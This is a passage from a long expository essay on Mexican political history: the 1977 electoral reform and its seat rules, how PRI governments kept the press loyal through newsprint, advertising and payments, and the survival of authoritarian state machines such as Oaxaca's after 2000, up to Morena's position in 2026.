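If every seat had come from a district, the opposition would have held about 1 percent of the chamber. The reform raised its share to 26 percent and left the PRI with 74 percent. The PRI could lose 33 districts and still have the two-thirds it needed to amend the constitution, or lose 99 and still have an ordinary majority.

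Under the 1963 rule, a party's extra seats depended only on its own votes. After 1977, the minority parties had to divide a fixed number of seats. If the Communists in the example take three points from the main opposition party, that party loses ten seats and the PRI loses none. The PAN opposed the change because it wanted to remain the main opposition party.

### Did the rules keep the opposition divided?

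Diaz-Cayeros and Magaloni (2001), in *Party Dominance and the Logic of Electoral Design in Mexico's Transition*, argue that this mixture of seats protected the PRI because the districts gave the largest party a larger share of seats than of votes, and the proportional seats discouraged the other parties from uniting against it.

In a system with only single-member districts, the runner-up in a district gets no seat, so small parties have good reason to merge or agree on a candidate. Political scientists call this tendency Duverger's law, after the French scholar Maurice Duverger. Proportional seats weaken it, because a party can stay separate and still enter Congress. If the five minority parties in the example merged, they would still share the same 100 seats, but four of their leaders would no longer lead a party. The 60-district limit made merging even less attractive, because a merged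 party that won 60 districts would have lost its claim to the proportional seats and finished with 60 deputies, compared with 104 for the separate parties.

The 1997 results show how many districts the opposition could lose by splitting its vote. According to figures in *The PRI's Choice* (Brinegar, Morgenstern and Nielson, 2006), the PRI won 165 of the 300 districts with 39 percent of the vote, while the PAN and the PRD won only 134 with a combined 52 percent. Joint candidates would probably have won many more, although some PAN voters would have refused to vote for the PRD, and some PRD voters would have refused to vote for the PAN.

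The argument that the PRI wanted to keep its opponents apart explains the 1990s better than 1977. The party still won 65 percent of the vote in 1985, so it would have won most districts even against a single opponent. Dividing the opposition mattered much more once the PRI's vote fell towards half. Even then, the opposition parties' disagreements about the economy would have made an alliance difficult under any rules.

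Comparisons between countries also suggest that electoral rules had a limited effect. Greene finds that dominant party systems and competitive democracies elect about the same average number of legislators per district. That number changed before the ruling party's defeat in only three of twelve cases. But this average does not capture how Mexico combined two kinds of seats, so it is weak evidence against Diaz-Cayeros and Magaloni's argument.

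Later laws give the clearest evidence that the PRI wanted to keep its opponents divided. The 1977 rules let several parties nominate the same person, and Cárdenas used this in 1988 to run as the candidate of the PRI's satellite parties and others. In 1990 Congress barred parties from nominating a candidate whom another party had already registered. PRI legislators added further limits on joint candidates in 1996 because, according to Brinegar and colleagues, the PRI had beaten a divided opposition in 1994 and thought a united one would probably win.

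### Guerrillas and empty victories

Another explanation is that the government was worried about people who had given up on elections. *Electoral Reform in Mexico's Hegemonic Party System* describes the 1977 reform as pre-emptive, since pressure from the opposition parties played little part in it. The government had faced guerrillas, student unrest and independent unions. Turnout was falling, especially in cities, where the caciques could not reach people. In 1976 the peso also lost much of its value, and the government quarrelled with business.

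Jesús Reyes Heroles, the interior minister, thought radicals were easier to control if they competed openly than if they worked underground. The reform came too late to end the war in Guerrero, where soldiers had killed Lucio Cabañas in 1974. Some urban groups were still fighting, but the reform probably offered more to young people who had not yet joined them.

Reyes Heroles also seems to have hoped that competition would improve the PRI by forcing it to replace decrepit local bosses with better candidates. Many in the party did not welcome the competition. The PRI's representative on the electoral commission and the PPS both opposed registering the Mexican Democratic Party, but the commission registered it anyway.

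The government could take the risk partly because it expected Mexico's large oil discoveries to make it rich. López Portillo hoped that prosperity would reduce the appeal of the radical left. Chang and Higashijima (2021) argue in *The Choice of Electoral Systems in Electoral Autocracies* that autocrats with plenty of resources generally use proportional representation to reduce the threat from the public and prevent new opposition from emerging. Mexico fits this pattern only partly, because three-quarters of its seats still came from districts.

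Fear of unrest and a wish to divide the opposition are compatible explanations for the reform. *Electoral Reform in Mexico's Hegemonic Party System* also reports that the government expected the new parties to draw protest votes away from the PAN, and that easy registration may have been meant to prevent a united party of the left. But the PRI's majority was in no danger in 1977, so the party did not need to divide its opponents to keep control of Congress. The fear of losing people to protest or revolt better explains why it acted then, though the wish to divide its opponents helps explain why it chose these rules.

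### Guarantees for the largest party

As its vote fell, the PRI changed the rules to protect its majority. A 1986 reform, which the satellites supported, enlarged the chamber to 500 seats and raised the number of proportional seats to 200, some of which the PRI could now receive. If the largest party won less than half of both the votes and the seats, it would get enough proportional seats to reach 251, a bare majority.

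At the next election, in 1988, the PRI won only 233 districts. It needed proportional seats, which had once been reserved for its opponents, to raise its total to 260 and give it control of the chamber that certified Salinas's victory.

In 1990 Congress replaced this guarantee with a more generous one. The largest party would get a majority if it won at least 35 percent of the vote, plus two more seats for each point above that, up to 60 percent. With 40 percent, it would have had about 261 seats. The PAN agreed in exchange for a new voter register and more say for the opposition in running elections, and the deal split the PAN. The PRI did not need the guarantee in 1991, when it won 61 percent.

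A 1993 reform removed the guarantee but still favoured the PRI. A party with 42 percent of the vote would receive about 84 of the 200 proportional seats, so it would need only 167 districts for a majority of 251. In 1994 the PRI took 60 percent of the seats with half of the vote. The 1996 reform limited any party's share of seats to eight percentage points above its share of the vote.

### Did the reform help the PRI?

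For about ten years the reform worked much as the government had hoped. The opposition won one district in 1982, and its new deputies criticised the government and one another but could defeat neither. Five new parties had gained registration by 1985. The PRI kept its majority in the chamber for twenty years after the reform, although nobody can say how long that majority would have lasted without the reform.

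The reform also gave the PRI's opponents salaries, legislative experience and a public platform. The left used its legal status to build larger parties. The Communists merged with other groups in 1981 and again in 1987, and the resulting Mexican Socialist Party gave its registration to the PRD in 1989. Conditional registration may have slowed the left's unification but did not prevent it.

The satellite parties were less reliable than the PRI had expected. In 1985 the PPS and the PARM together won less than 4 percent of the congressional vote. In 1988, with Cárdenas as their presidential candidate, they and the PFCRN won 27 percent. Most of those voters had been drawn by Cárdenas, and by 1994 the three parties had under 3 percent.

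The reform may also have made the opposition more moderate. In Greene's survey, office-seekers who joined the opposition when repression was lower held less extreme economic views, and legal parties were presumably safer to join. But at first the reform widened the range of views on the ballot by adding Communists and Trotskyists.

*Preemptive multipartism and democratic transitions* (Skigin and Pérez-Liñán, 2025) finds that authoritarian governments often face this trade-off. Allowing several parties lowers the risk of revolt from below but makes a slow transition to democracy from above more likely. Mexico's experience fits both findings.

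### The proportional seats in 2026

Mexico still elects 300 deputies from districts and 200 by proportional representation, but the governing coalition wants to change the system. In March 2026 President Sheinbaum proposed keeping the 200 seats but taking control of them away from party leaders. About half would have gone to the losing district candidates with the best results, and voters would have chosen the rest directly. She also aimed to cut the cost of elections by a quarter.

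Infobae's *Estas son las frases con las que el PT y Verde votaron* (2026) reports that the bill received 259 votes in favor and 234 against on 11 March, well short of the two-thirds it needed. Two small parties allied with Morena, Sheinbaum's party, voted against it. The leader of the Labor Party's deputies argued that the reforms of 1977 and 1996 had allowed minorities to reach power, including the left in 2018. Unlike the PRI's old satellite parties, these allies have enough seats to block a constitutional change.

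In November Sheinbaum confirmed that she would send another bill after the 2027 elections, according to OKpolítico's *Sheinbaum buscará reformar la figura de legisladores plurinominales y reducir gasto electoral* (2026). Some Morena legislators want to abolish the proportional deputies. Infobae's *Comisión del INE aprueba mantener reparto de plurinominales por partido* (2026) reports that Ricardo Monreal, who leads the party in the chamber, supports the idea but has ruled it out for now.

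The opposition has a different complaint, about the eight-point limit. ConstitutionNet's *Bargaining Among Partners* explains that the limit applies to each party separately, so coalition parties can stay under it by dividing their winning candidates among themselves. In 2024 Morena and its allies won 73 percent of the chamber's seats with 54 percent of the vote. On 30 November 2026 the electoral institute voted nine to one to keep counting each party separately in 2027, while PAN politicians occupied its meeting room. The opposition parties said they would appeal to the electoral tribunal, according to Infobae's *Cuántos plurinominales tendría la oposición con el modelo que reclama al INE* (2026).

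## How was the press kept loyal?

The 1977 reform gave opposition parties a little free airtime each month, but Mexicans got most of their political news from privately owned newspapers and broadcasters. The government seldom had to censor these outlets, because their owners and reporters depended on it for paper, advertising, extra income and licences, which they could lose if they offended it.

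### Paper on credit

In the early 1930s, newspapers bought their paper from a private monopoly, the San Rafael mill, and complained about prices and shortages. In 1935, President Lázaro Cárdenas's government set up a state company, PIPSA, to make and import newsprint. PIPSA sold paper cheaply and on credit. But this put publishers in debt to the government, and if they fell behind on payments, PIPSA could demand the whole sum at once or stop delivering.

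This threat worked best against publications with little money. *How the Mexican Media Became Quasi-Public Servants* (Baker, 2010) gives two examples of papers that got around it. *El Norte*, in the northern industrial city of Monterrey, imported its own newsprint, and *Zeta*, in Tijuana, printed across the border in San Diego. The Los Angeles Times' *Mexico Allows Newspapers to Import Own Newsprint* says PIPSA had a complete monopoly on imports until 1990, so *El Norte* must have had special permission or found a loophole.

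### Advertisements and envelopes

Ministries and state companies were also large advertisers, and officials could decide which papers got their business. Where advertising was not enough, the government could offer smaller favours. The Columbia Journalism Review quotes a list by the political scientist Chappell Lawson that includes forgiven taxes, subsidised utilities and free reports from the state news agency.

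The offices that reporters covered paid them directly. Mexicans called these payments *embute* or *chayote*. *El Olimpo fracturado* (Burkholder de la Rosa, 2010), a history of the Mexico City newspaper *Excélsior*, traces them to the Cárdenas years, when wages were miserable. Miguel Ángel Granados Chapa, who worked at *Excélsior* around 1970, recalled that an average reporter there earned 8,000 pesos and could make 75,000 with the payments from his beat. The higher figure probably applied only to the best beats, such as the presidency and Congress, which reporters competed to get.

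A reporter could also earn an 11 percent commission when the ministry he covered bought advertising, according to another former employee. On an order worth 100,000 pesos, that came to more than his salary. A story that annoyed the ministry therefore cost him money, even if his editor was happy to print it.

Politicians could also buy a *gacetilla*, a paid item that the paper printed as if it were news. Nieman Reports puts the average price at about 30,000 US dollars, more than an ordinary advertisement cost. Typical items announced that a governor had opened a primary school or had sent the president a greeting after a trip abroad. A governor's next post depended on the president and the people around him, who read the newspapers. The governor may have been paying to reach only them, since few other readers in the capital can have cared about a new school.

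Many editors didn't have to be paid or threatened over a particular story, because owners and journalists toned down their coverage before anybody complained. Granados Chapa called this "environmental censorship", according to *¿La publicidad oficial puede posibilitar la crítica periodística?* (Arellano Mora, 2019).

### Television

Television reached nearly everyone, while newspapers had a small and mostly educated readership. Broadcasters needed a federal licence, which the government could refuse to renew. Televisa, formed in 1973 when the main commercial broadcaster merged with its rival, had a monopoly on commercial television until 1993, according to the Reuters Institute.

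The constitution opposed monopolies, but PRI governments usually tolerated them. *The Persistence of Monopolies* (Paxman, 2020) attributes this mainly to a belief among politicians and the business elite that they needed each other. Televisa's owner, Emilio Azcárraga Milmo, openly called himself a soldier of the PRI. He had a very profitable business to protect, and a president who took away his licences would have lost the easiest way to reach voters. The licences therefore worked more as a reward that both sides wanted to continue than as a threat.

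### How Excélsior lost its editor

*Excélsior* belonged to a cooperative of its own workers, who elected Julio Scherer as editor in August 1968 by 395 votes to 322. President Díaz Ordaz had helped Scherer's faction win a fight for control of the paper three years earlier. During the student protests in the summer of 1968, its editorials mostly supported the government and even blamed foreign agents. But the day after the killings at Tlatelolco, the paper called the official response neither prudent nor adequate.

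The Interior Ministry then rented an office near the newspaper for members whom the cooperative had suspended or expelled, and paid them the equivalent of their lost wages to keep fighting Scherer. Díaz Ordaz had helped to defeat several of them in 1965. Burkholder de la Rosa thinks Díaz Ordaz wanted to restrain Scherer, not remove him, because a few fairly frank newspapers were useful and a right-wing *Excélsior* might have caused him other problems.

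Echeverría, who had arranged these payments as interior minister, needed a more democratic image when he became president. He took Scherer on his tours and let the paper report on corruption and the guerrillas. In 1971 opponents of Scherer asked Fidel Velázquez, the head of the CTM, for men to help them storm the building. Velázquez telephoned Echeverría and then told Scherer's opponents they would get no help.

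In 1972 department stores, including Liverpool and El Palacio de Hierro, stopped advertising in *Excélsior* because they thought it too left-wing. Burkholder de la Rosa finds that the presidency had encouraged them. President Echeverría also warned Julio Scherer, the newspaper's editor, about the boycott and offered him money to survive it. For about six months, advertisements for state companies replaced the stores' advertisements, so a newspaper that criticised the government depended on the government for its income. The stores returned in December because they needed *Excélsior*'s readers for the Christmas season and had learned that Echeverría was using them.

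A land dispute brought Scherer down. In 1959 the newspaper's managers planned to acquire almost a million square metres of an ejido in the south of the capital, and promised the farmers compensation and other land in exchange. The cooperative deposited 20 million pesos for the farmers in 1973 but still owed them building plots. It had also offered its own members a choice of a plot, about 176,000 pesos or a share in a 30-year trust.

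On 10 June 1976 the farmers occupied the site. The police did not remove them, and Televisa campaigned for them. The occupation must have worried many members of the cooperative, who had money or a future house at stake. Most of them worked in the print shop and had taken little interest in the editors' quarrels.

Regino Díaz Redondo, a friend of Scherer's who now chaired the cooperative's administrative council, called an assembly for 8 July. The night before, Scherer's group tried to print a page warning readers that the paper's editorial line might change, but the page never appeared. Díaz Redondo's supporters wore straw hats to recognise one another and filled the front rows. They kept Scherer's allies from running the debate, and the assembly suspended Scherer and six others. Scherer's group telephoned Echeverría for help, but he did not answer. That afternoon Scherer left the building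 with most of the reporters.

Many accounts say simply that Echeverría removed Scherer. Burkholder de la Rosa agrees that the government was behind the pressure, but he gives equal weight to the paper's own history. *Excélsior* really had broken its promise to the farmers and lost money on a badly run publishing company, and Scherer had fallen out with old allies. The strongest evidence against the government is that the police let an illegal occupation continue for a month, which they would hardly have done if the president had wanted to protect the newspaper. This shows that Echeverría allowed Scherer's removal, but it is weaker evidence that he planned the vote.

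The government made *Excélsior* loyal but also less valuable. More than 200 writers left in protest, according to the reference article *Excélsior (Mexico City)*, and some founded new publications that the government found harder to control.

### López Portillo and Proceso

Scherer launched the weekly magazine *Proceso* on 6 November 1976. The new president, López Portillo, first tried to win it over. In a sample of issues from 1976 to 2018, Arellano Mora found as many as 33 official advertisements in a single issue from López Portillo's term.

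*Proceso* kept criticising the government, and in 1982 President López Portillo's press chief, Francisco Galindo Ochoa, organised an advertising boycott of the magazine. López Portillo defended the boycott on 7 June, Mexico's Press Freedom Day, saying *no pago para que me peguen*, "I don't pay them to hit me". Sasaki says on his personal website that the loss of income forced *Proceso* to close a new service that supplied articles to more than 50 newspapers. If so, the boycott reduced the magazine's reach, even though the magazine survived.

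The next president, Miguel de la Madrid, kept official advertising in *Proceso* low, and some issues had none. His six years account for 6.47 percent of the official advertising that Arellano Mora counted over 42 years, less than half of an even share. The magazine survived by selling copies and commercial advertising. Arellano Mora found that nearly 70 percent of its cover stories criticised, questioned or denounced somebody. This figure covers the whole period, so we can't tell from it whether the magazine became more cautious in the months after the boycott.

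She also found that about 95 percent of the official advertising came from less powerful bodies, such as universities, the fine arts institute and a state publishing house. The magazine did not criticise these advertisers on its covers, which she thinks may have been a mild form of capture. Another possible reason is that a body like the fine arts institute rarely makes cover news.

*Proceso* was unusually hard to punish. Its founders were famous and already had a following among educated readers, who would pay for a magazine because it was critical. A small provincial paper that lost its official advertising could not count on such readers.

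### What money could buy without an office

| Instrument | What it could achieve | What limited it | Did it need public office? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsprint | Stop a paper from printing | Some papers imported paper or printed abroad | Yes |
| Official advertising | Keep a weak paper alive or starve it | Popular titles could sell space to others | Yes, because public budgets paid for it |
| Private advertising boycott | Cut income for a few months | The firms lost customers too | No |
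| Payments to reporters | Soften coverage of one office | Other reporters or papers could publish the story | No |
| Paid items | Put a politician's message on the page | Readers could ignore it | No |
| Broadcasting licences | Keep an owner friendly for decades | The government needed the broadcaster | Yes |
| Withholding police protection | Leave a paper exposed to its enemies | It needed an existing dispute | Yes |

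A company with enough money could have paid reporters as a ministry did, but it could not have offered them the interviews and leaks that made a government beat worth having. In the *Excélsior* case, the methods that needed only money, three years of wages for Scherer's opponents and the stores' boycott, did not remove him. He lost his post when the police let the farmers stay on the land and his own colleagues turned against him.

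### A livelier press outside the capital

Daniel Cosío Villegas, a historian who wrote for *Excélsior*, thought Mexican newspapers printed little of importance. Smith (2018) argues in *The Mexican press and civil society, 1940-1976* that this view comes from looking mainly at Mexico City's serious papers. According to Resenha Crítica's *The Mexican Press and Civil Society 1940-1976*, Smith says the view leaves out the tabloids and the many regional papers. He titles his chapter on the regional press "How to control the press (badly)".

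One of Smith's examples is Judith Reyes, who later became known as a protest singer. She ran a newspaper called *Acción* in the northern state of Chihuahua to print what other papers refused to, according to González de Bustamante (2021), in *Smith, Mexican Press and Civil Society*.

Local politicians who could not buy a journalist sometimes humiliated or attacked him. In the 1940s, kidnappers in the town of Apizaco dressed a journalist in women's clothes and left him by the main square. The police arrested him, and the next morning the authorities gathered a crowd to jeer at him when they let him go. Such treatment suggests that payments and advertising worked less well in the provinces, where officials also had less money.

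The historian Vanessa Freije has found more conflict in the national press too. In *Citizens of Scandal* (2020), she describes how, from the 1960s onwards, reporters exposed corruption and abuse, often using leaks from officials who wanted to hurt their rivals.

A critical local press did not necessarily threaten the PRI as a whole. Stories about a brutal governor could help a president decide whom to remove, much as the protests in Guerrero had in 1960. The president was much safer from criticism. A paper in Chihuahua also could not show people across the country that others were angry too. National television could have done that, so the PRI's control of Televisa probably mattered more to the party's survival than its control of any newspaper.

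Airtime in election campaigns is one measure of that hold. In 1988 Televisa's news gave Carlos Salinas far more time than his rivals. He still had the worst official result of any PRI presidential candidate up to then, so favourable coverage could not make up for six years of economic crisis. By 2000 coverage of the main candidates was much more even. It is hard to tell how much the opposition gained from this, because broadcasters had more reason to cover its candidates as they became more popular.

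### Why control weakened

On 20 April 1990 President Salinas let newspapers import their own newsprint, subject to a 15 percent tariff. The Inter American Press Association's *Mexico* (1990) concluded that PIPSA no longer threatened the press, although the company was still growing. Alejandro Junco, the publisher of *El Norte*, had campaigned against PIPSA's monopoly for two decades. In 1993 he started a Mexico City newspaper, *Reforma*, which was funded mainly by private advertising and forbade its reporters to take money from officials.

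Salinas still tried to influence the news after the paper monopoly ended. The Los Angeles Times reported that his government then withdrew the state banks' advertisements from *El Financiero*, a business daily critical of the government. Direct payments and self-censorship also continued. But the government was selling the banks, and once they had private owners it could no longer tell them where to advertise.

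Television changed more slowly. In 1993 the government sold its own channels to a private company, TV Azteca, and Televisa had to compete for viewers. The new owner was also friendly to the government, so competition did not bring neutral news at once. Azcárraga Milmo died in 1997, and his son took over the heavily indebted company and said that its business was not to serve a party. By then the PRI was about to lose its majority in Congress, and an owner who backed only one party risked having no allies in the next government.

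Loyalty had also become unprofitable for newspapers. *Excélsior* barely survived the 1990s on government advertising. *Doors Closing on Once-Prominent Daily* (Cevallos, 2000) reported that its circulation had dropped from 100,000 to 25,000 in ten months. In October 2000 the cooperative's members threw out Díaz Redondo, 24 years after they had voted to suspend Scherer. President Vicente Fox of the PAN then cut off the paper's official support, but most of its readers had left before he took office.

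### Official advertising since the PRI

Governments of other parties have kept the system of official advertising. Televisa has received 17 percent of the federal advertising budget, TV Azteca 9.8 percent and the newspaper *El Universal* 2.7 percent, according to Media Ownership Monitor's *Give & Take*. A law in force since January 2019 was supposed to regulate this spending, but it created no independent body to check how officials award the contracts. According to Media Landscapes, newspapers have long relied on selling space to federal, state and municipal governments, legislatures, courts and political parties.

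Private advertising, which helped newspapers escape the PRI's control in the 1990s, now goes largely to technology companies. *Funding Journalism in Mexico* estimates that Alphabet and Meta, the owners of Google and Facebook, earned 60.7 billion pesos (about 3 billion dollars) from advertising in Mexico in 2022, almost half of what advertisers spent across all Mexican media. For a local newspaper with few other customers, a contract with the state governor may therefore be as hard to refuse as it was under the PRI.

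## What became of the party's machines in the states after 2000?

When Vicente Fox took office in December 2000, the PRI lost control of the federal budget and the ministries but kept more than half of the states. Some of its local organisations grew stronger under Fox, who was from the PAN, which suggests that they had not depended on favours from a PRI president. By Benton's count, the PRI held 17 of the 32 states (counting the capital as one) and just over half of the municipalities in the mid-2000s.

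The governors had more money than their predecessors. The states' share of public spending rose from about 11 percent in 1983 to 24 percent in 1995 and 27 percent in the mid-2000s. But most of that increase came while the PRI still held the presidency, so money alone doesn't explain why some governors became more powerful after 2000.

Governors also had less supervision. A PAN president could not promote a governor or end his career, as a PRI president could. Until the mid-2010s, federal auditors had no authority over unrestricted federal transfers to the states. State auditors answered to legislatures, which the governor's party often controlled. In 2005 the consultancy Aregional ranked Oaxaca last among the states in fiscal transparency.

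Oaxaca became the best-known example of an authoritarian enclave, a state or locality still run by undemocratic means after national politics has become competitive.

### Keeping a conflict local

*Boundary Control* (Gibson 2005) explains how such a place can survive inside a democracy. Gibson starts from the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider's idea that the stronger side in a fight wants everyone else to stay out, while the weaker side gains by drawing others in. A governor who controls the police, courts and legislature will usually beat his local opponents, so they need help from a national party, a federal investigator or a newspaper in the capital. Boundary control is the governor's effort to keep that help away.

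He does this in three places:

- Inside the state, he takes control of the legislature, the courts, the town halls and his own party's local branch.
- In national politics, he delivers votes and deputies, so that presidents and party leaders have a reason to leave him alone.
- Between the two, he decides who handles federal money, who represents federal agencies in the state and who runs for Congress.

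A governor who gains national influence also gains new enemies. A rival in the capital may want to destroy the governor's base in Oaxaca, for example, even without caring about democracy there.

### Oaxaca under José Murat

José Murat became governor of Oaxaca in 1998 against the wishes of the outgoing governor, Diódoro Carrasco. According to Gibson, Murat threatened to defect to the PRD unless the PRI nominated him. President Ernesto Zedillo gave in and compensated Carrasco by making him head of the Interior Ministry, where he worked against Murat for the next two years. The PRI's loss of the presidency to Fox in 2000 removed Carrasco from the ministry and freed Murat from his most dangerous opponent.

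Murat then removed mayors, as presidents had once removed governors. Mexican governors can remove a municipal government in cases of disorder if the state legislature agrees, and Murat controlled the legislature. In five years he suspended or removed the authorities in 140 of Oaxaca's 570 municipalities, 48 of them under opposition control. The PRD, the PAN and Convergencia, a party of former PRI politicians, together held 71 town halls after the local elections of 2001 and 47 by the middle of 2003.

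Oaxaca's state government got more than 90 percent of its revenue from the federal government. Federal delegates were supposed to monitor the money earmarked for particular programmes, but within two years of Fox's election Governor Murat had replaced them with his own choices. After he removed the environment ministry's delegate, the minister said only that delegates needed "a good working relationship with the governors". Fox needed PRI votes in Congress, and Murat had filled Oaxaca's delegation there with his own supporters. In 2003 the PRI won all 11 of the state's federal districts.

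Murat's opponents eventually brought in outsiders. Gabino Cué, the mayor of the state capital and a former ally of Carrasco, wanted to run for governor in 2004 with the support of both the PAN and the PRD. The local branches of both parties, which Murat had largely co-opted, refused. Cué went to the parties' national leaders, who imposed the alliance because Murat had become an important ally of Roberto Madrazo, the PRI's national president.

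Officially, the PRI's Ulises Ruiz beat Cué by 47.5 percent to 44.3, amid reports of widespread fraud. A PRD politician who had rejected the alliance won about 4 percent, more than the margin of victory. The local press reported that Murat had paid for some of that candidate's publicity. The PRI also won 18 of the 25 state legislative districts, because Cué's support was concentrated in the towns.

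In June 2006, police under Oaxaca's governor, Ruiz, tried to clear striking teachers from the centre of the state capital. A broad protest movement then held much of the city for months and demanded his resignation, and the conflict became national news. The Senate considered removing him through the old procedure of declaring that the state's powers had disappeared, but decided against it. Fox sent federal police, who retook the city, and Ruiz stayed in office. The PAN had just won a disputed presidential election and needed the PRI's legislators to attend the new president's swearing-in, which the left had promised to prevent.

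By contrast, Argentina's president removed the rulers of Santiago del Estero province in April 2004 after a scandal over two murders. National attention therefore helps a governor's opponents only if someone in the capital has the power to act and a reason to use it.

### A test in 570 municipalities

Gibson based his argument on two cases, which he chose because both were authoritarian. Benton tested the same idea on a larger scale, using Oaxaca's 1995 law on customary elections, which exclude parties. If isolation from national politics helps local bosses, people in municipalities with customary elections should vote less often in federal elections, and the leading party there should win by larger margins. The study covers the federal elections of 1994, just before the law, and those of 1997, 2000 and 2003. It controls for poverty, literacy, religion, language and municipal spending.

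| Federal election | Extra abstention under custom | Extra PRI vote under custom | Winner's average margin, custom | Winner's average margin, parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | No clear difference | No clear difference | 39.7 | 26.3 |
| 1997 | 6.4 | 2.0 | 34.4 | 19.5 |
| 2000 | 9.0 | 2.4 | 31.6 | 17.3 |
| 2003 | 5.0 | −1.9 | 29.7 | 21.6 |

All the figures are percentage points, and the margins are the model's estimates. The abstention results support the argument well, because the gap appeared only after the law changed. The margins support it less well, because they were already 13 points larger in 1994 in the places that would adopt the customary system. That gap barely grew afterwards, and by 2003 it had shrunk to eight points. The law may only have recognised an isolation that already existed.

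*The (Authoritarian) Governor's Dilemma* (Benton 2012) finds that among municipalities the PRI controlled, the customary system was most likely where the party was very strong or was losing ground. The state party's own results predicted adoption better than federal results did, which suggests that the governor's people made the choice. In opposition municipalities, the system was most likely where the PRI was weakest, perhaps because local leaders adopted it to keep the PRI out.

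Where another party finished first in 2000, it won by an average of 20 points in customary municipalities and less than 7 elsewhere. Benton concludes that local leaders could change party and take their voters with them. A community that makes decisions in an assembly might also vote together without a boss telling it to. Under either explanation, the PRI could lose a whole village at once.

### Why presidents tolerated some governors

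Gibson thinks undemocratic governors often survive because they are useful to presidents. In *The Politics of Subnational Undemocratic Regime Reproduction in Argentina and Mexico*, Giraudy tests this by comparing how much presidents spent in undemocratic states and provinces, including Mexican states under Fox. She finds that presidents sustained only a handful of them, because the rest could not give a president what he needed.

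Her later book explains the difference, as described in *La supervivencia de los gobernadores poco democráticos en Argentina y México* (Degiustti 2017). A president can put pressure on a governor through money or through his party. Mexican presidents had little federal money to hand out as they chose, so a PAN president's main threat to a PRI governor was to strengthen the governor's local opponents. A governor who feared this would cooperate, and the president then had a reason to keep him in place.

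Her example is Puebla, a large state east of Mexico City, where governors had too little personal control over the state government to resist such pressure. They cooperated and survived with the president's help. In Oaxaca, the governor held power personally, officials owed their positions to him, and he used the state's resources for his own ends. A president could not easily build up an opposition there, and the regime survived without presidential support.

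Mario Marín, who became governor of Puebla in 2005, also survived a national scandal. His police had arrested the journalist Lydia Cacho in another state after she wrote about a child-abuse ring. In 2006 the press published a recording in which a businessman appeared to thank Marín for the arrest. Marín finished his term, and police arrested him only in 2021.

The theory is weaker on how such regimes end. Degiustti objects that it allows only one way for them to end, in which the president fails to win the governor's cooperation and the governor then loses his local support. It also doesn't explain why only some governors can keep their party united for decades. Fox's treatment of Murat only partly fits the theory, because Fox's government did little to stop Murat until the PAN's leaders joined the 2004 alliance.

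### The alliances of 2010

On 4 July 2010, twelve states elected governors. The PAN and the PRD ran joint candidates in several of them and defeated the PRI in Oaxaca, Puebla and Sinaloa, three states it had governed since 1929. Cué won Oaxaca on his second attempt, by about eight points.

The PRI won the other nine states that day, taking three of them from its rivals, so it was not collapsing nationally. Unlike Oaxaca's, Puebla's regime had relied on the president, but both lost to the same kind of alliance. The PAN and the left had stayed apart in presidential elections because they disagreed about the economy. Governors do not set trade policy or sell state companies, so the two parties could more easily agree to remove one. Gibson's later book, also called *Boundary Control*, attributes Oaxaca's change to local activists, civic groups and national party leaders. Federal officials mostly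 kept their distance, and usually helped the governor when they did intervene.

All three winners had once belonged to the PRI. Mario López Valdez, who won in Sinaloa, had been a PRI senator until a few months before the election. Such candidates brought contacts and brokers with them, so the PRI lost both the office and part of its organisation to its opponents.

### Back to the presidency, and out of the states

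The PRI won back the presidency in 2012 with Enrique Peña Nieto, who took 38 percent of the vote. Presidents under the old system had usually chosen a minister to succeed them, but Peña Nieto had been governor of the State of Mexico, the country's most populous state, which the party had never lost.

The governors who had made the party's return possible then helped to discredit it. Javier Duarte of Veracruz fled in 2016 while under investigation for corruption and later went to prison. That year the PRI lost Veracruz, Tamaulipas, Durango and Quintana Roo, all for the first time. In 2018 its presidential candidate received 16 percent of the vote, and Andrés Manuel López Obrador won the presidency for Morena, the party he had founded.

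The party still had 12 governorships at the beginning of 2021. It lost all eight that were up for election that June. Morena took Oaxaca and Hidalgo in 2022 and the State of Mexico in 2023. In 2026 the PRI holds two governorships, in the northern states of Coahuila and Durango, and 36 of the 500 seats in the Chamber of Deputies. Coahuila is the only state that no other party has governed since 1929. In both states the PRI won its latest victory in alliance with the PAN and the PRD, which had once combined to remove it.

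This rapid loss looks like the tipping that ended the party's national dominance. Once the PRI seemed unlikely to win the presidency again, an ambitious mayor or broker had little reason to wait for the party to reward him.

### Did Morena take over the machines?

Many PRI politicians moved towards Morena. In Oaxaca, José Murat's son Alejandro won back the governorship for the PRI in 2016. He later left the party, supported Claudia Sheinbaum for president and entered the Senate for Morena in 2024. After Morena won Sinaloa, Sonora and Campeche in 2021, López Obrador gave their outgoing PRI governors diplomatic posts in Madrid, Barcelona and Santo Domingo. Critics saw the posts as rewards for not resisting Morena, though nobody has proved there was a deal. Echeverría had used embassies in much the same way.

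But the transfer was not complete. Salomón Jara, who won Oaxaca for Morena in 2022, came from the PRD and had spent years opposing the PRI. A former governor can also bring much less to a new party than a sitting one, because he no longer controls the budget or the police.

The argument that Morena has rebuilt the PRI's system is stronger for national institutions. Morena and its allies govern 24 states and have enough deputies to amend the constitution. In 2024 Morena replaced Mexico's appointed judges with elected ones. Only about 13 percent of voters took part in the first judicial election, in June 2025, and every winning Supreme Court candidate had appeared on lists of whom to vote for that circulated beforehand. A 2025 constitutional amendment will bring back, from 2030, the ban on consecutive terms that kept legislators and mayors dependent on the PRI's leaders.

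Agustina Giraudy and Kent Eaton argue that federalism in Argentina, Brazil, Mexico and the United States has sheltered undemocratic state governments from democratic national ones, according to American University's summary of their article (*Agustina Giraudy, Subnational Undemocratic Regimes in the Americas*, 2026). Morena now holds Mexico's presidency and most of its governorships. Opponents of a Morena governor would have to seek help from a president of the governor's own party, as opponents of PRI governors once did.

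Morena's public spending is the best evidence against the comparison with the PRI. Its largest programme pays a pension to everyone over 65, and the constitution guarantees it. Officials cannot legally withhold it from a town or a pensioner for supporting the opposition, so in the punishment game, loyal and disloyal places receive nearly the same. Morena can still claim credit for the pension. The government field workers who enrol recipients may leave the impression that the money comes from the party, and some people may fear that another party would take it away.

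Morena's popularity also has a simpler explanation than the PRI's did in 1994. According to official figures, the share of Mexicans living in poverty fell from about 42 percent in 2018 to about 30 percent in 2024, while the minimum wage rose steeply. Sheinbaum won about 60 percent of the vote in 2024, in an election run by an independent authority. Morena first won the presidency as an opposition party, without control of the federal budget, and it has nothing like the PRI's compulsory links with unions and peasant organisations. Its small allies also blocked Sheinbaum's electoral reform in March 2026.

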